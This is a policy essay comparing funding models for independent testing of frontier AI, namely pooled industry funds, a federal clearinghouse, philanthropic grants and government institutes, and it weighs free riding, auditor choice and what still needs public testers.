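Koivula and Tlaie expected each company to contribute about $10m to $50m, based on capital spending of $19bn to $100bn. They compare this with the average audit fee of a large American company. Capital spending has since risen sharply. If all of the $730bn that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 counted, the same percentage would bring in $365m, an average of $91m per company. The total would be more than twice the combined cost of AISI and the fully equipped CAISI that IFP describes.

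The formula, like a levy on capital spending, works less well for OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent much of their computing power. If the fund also counted commitments, Anthropic would owe about $35m on the $70.7bn due in the year to September 2027. A fair formula would have to include rented computing without charging both the developer and the data centre's owner for the same machines.

Rotation is meant to stop a tester from becoming too attached to one company. It also loses knowledge, because each new tester has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. With only a handful of qualified organisations, the fund might soon run out of replacements. Auditors of Gujarat's factories also had to rotate, and their experience suggests that rotation does little if the company picks the next auditor, which it could not do under the pooled fund.

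Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which testers can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Such penalties would be hard to enforce in a voluntary fund, since a company could leave instead of accepting one. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, would bring together the first members and provide the first money. If the Forum also wrote the fund's rules, the companies could influence which testers qualified without choosing them directly.

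Free riding is a more basic problem. Suppose six companies could each pay $30m, and every dollar of testing is worth $3 to the industry, shared equally among them. Each company then gets back 50 cents for every dollar it puts in.

| Choice of one company while the other five pay | Size of the fund | Its share of the benefit | Its contribution | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $180m | $90m | $30m | $60m |
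| Does not pay | $150m | $75m | $0 | $75m |

Each company does better by staying out, whatever the others do, but if all six stay out, each misses out on a gain of $60m. In practice, the benefits would be unequal and harder to measure. A small group might also cooperate where a large one would not, because everyone would notice who hadn't paid. The fund could limit free riding by testing only its members' models, but then the companies least interested in safety would go untested. A law making contributions compulsory would solve the free-riding problem and turn the fund into something close to a levy.

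Pooling has an advantage over direct payment even if membership is voluntary. A tester with one paying client risks all of its income when it publishes a harsh report. If a fund with six members contributing equally paid the tester instead, and one member left over the report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income and could continue to pay the tester.

### A federal clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and private auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign one to each audit. Developers would opt in and pay fees.

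Like the pooled fund, this would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, but here a public body would make the choice and could withdraw accreditation from an auditor that did bad work. In the memo, the clearinghouse is also meant to support new auditing firms. Developers tend to prefer organisations they already know, so the clearinghouse could assign newcomers a few simple audits to give them the experience they need for harder ones.

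The clearinghouse needs enough auditors to choose from when it assigns them. Suppose it has accredited eight firms, but only three can test for biological risks. If one of these has recently worked for the developer and another is busy, the clearinghouse has only one firm left to assign. Accreditation standards would also need to strike a balance, because strict ones would leave few firms and loose ones would let in firms that could not do the work.

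The authors prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a White House that could replace its director might influence who gets accredited or which auditor gets a sensitive case. Private auditors would at least have their own staff and could object in public more easily than CAISI officials can.

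The opt-in fee may limit the clearinghouse more than politics does. A developer that can hire its own auditor, or give METR access without paying, has little reason to pay for an auditor it cannot choose. It might pay if the clearinghouse's audits counted towards a state's legal requirement or were necessary for government contracts. Without such a benefit, the clearinghouse would lose customers, just as an institute that charged for voluntary tests would.

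### Donations and project grants

Donations let a tester work without charging anyone fees, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that grants for single projects are badly suited to independent testing. A project can produce a good study, but when it ends, the team may break up and lose its computing power just as developers release new models that need the same tests.

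A study of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 found that all of them ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, which tests models in African languages, relied on short-term credits from five sources, and its team had to apply for each separately. None of the twelve documented a permanent team with its own computing power and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's safety institute had a team and a mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

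Some projects need little money. For one of its speech-recognition studies, Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. Adan and colleagues rated Sunbird's independence as high because it controlled both the test's design and the resources to run it. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing never scored above partial independence.

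Twelve documented cases are a small sample, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Conditions in African research groups also differ from those at an American non-profit with $71m. The mechanism is still plausible elsewhere, because a tester that hires a specialist on a one-year grant has to start looking almost immediately for money to keep paying them.

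Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls grant money but only partly controls free credits, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls its budget but not all of the resources it needs. If a developer ended METR's free use of a public model, METR could use donated money to buy commercial access, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer wanted to keep private.

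Large gifts for general purposes avoid many of the problems of project grants. METR has used them to build a permanent staff. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and builds difficult tests, also has general support. Its *Our funding* lists a $22.7m grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after one of $8.5m in April 2025. Grants of that size can sustain a team for years, but they leave it vulnerable if its main donor changes priorities. METR reduces this risk by having many donors, though donors with similar views might all lose interest at once.

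### The models compared

The table includes a taxpayer-funded institute for comparison. "Coverage" means which developers a tester can examine under current rules or, for proposals, under the proposed rules.

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Stability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hired audit | The tested developer | The developer | Lasts while the client is satisfied or the law requires audits | Developers that want an audit or legally need one |
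| METR embedded at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, by invitation | Depends on donors and on Anthropic's consent | One developer, in depth |
| Pooled fund | Member companies, with some donors | The fund | Survives the loss of one member, but not of most | Members |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Depends on demand and political support | Developers that opt in |
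| General donations | Philanthropists | The tester chooses its own subjects | Good while large donors remain interested | Public models, and private ones by consent |
| Project grants | Philanthropists or public funders | The funder selects the project | Ends with the project | The subject of the grant |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute chooses its own subjects | Depends on budgets and ministers | Public models, and private ones by consent |

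Almost every row of the table includes the developer's consent in some form. The exception is an audit required by law, and even then the law has to specify what the auditor may see. Developers can consent to extensive access. For METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the four companies took part voluntarily and have no obligation to do so again.

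The funding models can also be combined. A compulsory charge could finance a pooled fund, and a clearinghouse could assign the testers. That would prevent free riding and stop developers from picking their auditors, though it would need a new law and a public body to run it. Donors could keep paying for research that no audit requirement covers.

### Work that still needs a government institute

Tests that rely on classified knowledge are the clearest case. To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester has to know which details are correct, and governments keep many of those details secret. The tester may not be able to tell the developer why an answer is a problem.

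Some testers could still work outside government. Private contractors run America's nuclear weapons laboratories, and a government could give selected AI testers security clearances too. It would have to provide the secret information, check the people who use it and decide who can read the results. It would probably also have to pay for the work, because a developer might not be allowed to see the report it had paid for.

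An institute can also advise officials confidentially more easily than outside testers can. An outside evaluator whose contract restricts publication may need a developer's permission to warn a ministry, and a donor-funded group may have no secure way to receive intelligence about an attack. A government that has to decide within days whether to restrict a model needs people who already have security clearances and know the model.

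Governments have less need to test foreign open-weight models such as Kimi K3 themselves, because a well-funded non-profit could run many of the same tests. Governments may still want their own results when they decide which models officials can use, but they could buy some of those results from outside testers.

Private auditing would give an institute the new task of checking the auditors by repeating a sample of their tests. A body that sells audits or takes developers' money would be a poor choice for this work. If private firms carried out twelve frontier audits a year and repeating one cost $2m, repeating three would cost $6m, or 60% of CAISI's current appropriation. A government that moved most testing to private firms would therefore still have to pay for public testers.
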